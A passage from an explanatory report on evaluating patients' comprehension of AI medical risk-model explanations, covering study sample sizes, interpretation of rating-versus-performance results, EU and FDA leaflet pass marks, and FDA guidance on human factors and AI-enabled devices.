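Four groups therefore need about 400 people. A margin of 5 points would require four times as many. The hospital would also need more people if it wanted firm conclusions about those with low literacy, because the precision of their results depends on the size of that subgroup.

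### Reading the four combinations

The hospital should define a "high" score and a "high" rating before it sees the results. A high score could mean that people reach the target for every primary objective and do clearly better than both the prediction-only and empty-explanation groups. A high rating could mean an average of at least "agree" that is also clearly above the average rating for the empty explanation.

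| Rating | Performance | Likely meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | People understand the explanation and feel that they do | Use it, and test whether it improves decisions |
| High | Low | People misread it without noticing, or the key doesn't match the question | Check the key, then rewrite the explanation before any patient sees it |
| Low | High | It is accurate but tiring, or it has made people aware of its limits | Read the comments and improve the wording, but keep the content |
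| Low | Low | People are lost and know it | Start again, or show the prediction with a person to explain it |

A high rating with low performance is the most dangerous result, because patients who think they have understood won't ask for help. The easiest result to mishandle is a low rating with high performance, since a designer who looked only at the ratings would discard an explanation that works.

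Some results won't fit into any of these rows because their confidence intervals are too wide. In that case, the study should collect more data rather than call the result "low" or "high".

### Pass marks for labels and leaflets

Tests of medicine labels and leaflets have explicit pass marks. FDA lets the company set a target for each primary objective, depending on how serious a misunderstanding would be, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval has to exceed that target. If the target is 80% and 200 people take part, about 86% of them have to answer correctly. Larger studies can pass with a lower percentage because their confidence intervals are narrower.

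The EU guideline gives an example of a much smaller test. At least 90% of participants should be able to find a piece of information, and 90% of those should show that they understand it. That makes 81% overall, or in practice 16 out of 20 people. The leaflet has to reach this separately on every question, and there are usually 12 to 15 questions.

With 20 people, the pass mark is not very precise. If only 70% of patients could answer a question, the leaflet would still pass on it 24% of the time. If 90% could answer each of 15 questions, and results were independent across questions, the leaflet would fail on at least one of them about half the time. Under the guideline, the test is meant as a tool for improving the leaflet, with revisions between rounds, and 20 people are enough to reveal a serious problem.

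This method is still in use. *Instructions on the readability and simplicity testing of the package leaflet* (2026), from the Croatian medicines agency HALMED, refers companies to the 2009 guideline. UK law also requires evidence that a leaflet reflects consultation with the patients it is for, according to *Best practice guidance on patient information leaflets* from the British medicines regulator MHRA.

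But passing hasn't made leaflets easy to read. RAPS, an organisation for regulatory professionals, reports that the European Commission later found their language often too complex, especially for older people and people with low literacy.

### Would the same thresholds suit AI explanations?

The EU rule against averaging would suit studies of AI explanations well, because an average can hide a feature that most participants get wrong. After the global-easy explanation in the heart disease experiment, participants had a seemingly tolerable average error of 0.19, but only 12 of the 49 correctly ticked HDL cholesterol. Under that rule, the explanation would have failed on this feature alone, and the researchers would have had to find out whether the text or the question was at fault.

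A threshold of 80% or more also makes sense for mistakes that could hurt someone, such as thinking that normal blood pressure is dangerous. It makes less sense for every detail, because a patient can use Ruth's explanation sensibly without remembering that the model looks at cholesterol in non-smokers with diabetes.

A pass mark is not enough, for two reasons. First, label comprehension studies have no comparison group, so they can't measure how much people learned from the label. That matters less for a medicine, where the aim is for people to know the dose, wherever they learned it. But if 85% of patients know that the model uses smoking before they read the explanation, the explanation can pass without having helped.

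Second, a company can test the exact leaflet that patients will receive, but an AI tool may produce a different explanation for every patient. The hospital can test all three of the heart disease tree's rules for high risk, but SHAP charts and language model texts have too many versions to test them all. If the hospital tested 20 randomly chosen explanations and all of them passed, up to 14% of the rest could still fail (the upper 95% confidence limit). It should therefore choose explanations at random from real output and add some that it expects to be difficult, such as those with surprising facts or features that lower the risk.

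### What regulators ask for

In the United States, the rules closest to a comprehension test concern human factors, meaning how people use a device and what mistakes they make. FDA issued final guidance on this in May 2026. Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, explains that a company must first determine whether its device involves critical tasks, where a mistake could cause serious harm. If it does, the company considers how complex the interface is, how people have used similar ones, and how well existing safeguards work. Depending on the answers, FDA recommends submitting either a test with users or a written reason for omitting one.

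Such a test would therefore reveal a misread explanation only if the company had included reading the explanation among the tasks it tested. The example of Ruth's tablets is a reason to include it. The guidance came into effect on 1 August 2026 and covers what companies submit, not how they should design the test.

In FDA's town hall on its guidance, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), staff described software that detects lesions in the gut. If the company improves the algorithm without changing the interface, a short summary is enough. That is sensible for a tool that marks lesions on a screen, but it may leave a gap for risk models. A new version of a risk model could rely on different features, and so give patients different explanations on a screen that looks the same.

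FDA's draft guidance on AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, deals with comprehension more directly and includes an appendix on evaluating usability. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, reports that FDA wants people beyond the immediate users to understand the device's logic and how to interpret its output. According to Design Science's *Impact of the New FDA Guidance (December 2025)* (2025), the draft matters a good deal for how companies must evaluate usability, the interpretation of information and safe decision-making, although it is not a human factors guidance. FDA published the draft in January 2025 as nonbinding recommendations, marked "not for implementation", and later put it on its list of guidance to finalise.

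Explanations written by language models may eventually have their own rules. In August 2026, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to assess these devices before they reach the market.

FDA clearance is currently little evidence that an AI device helps patients, let alone that its explanations do. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission.
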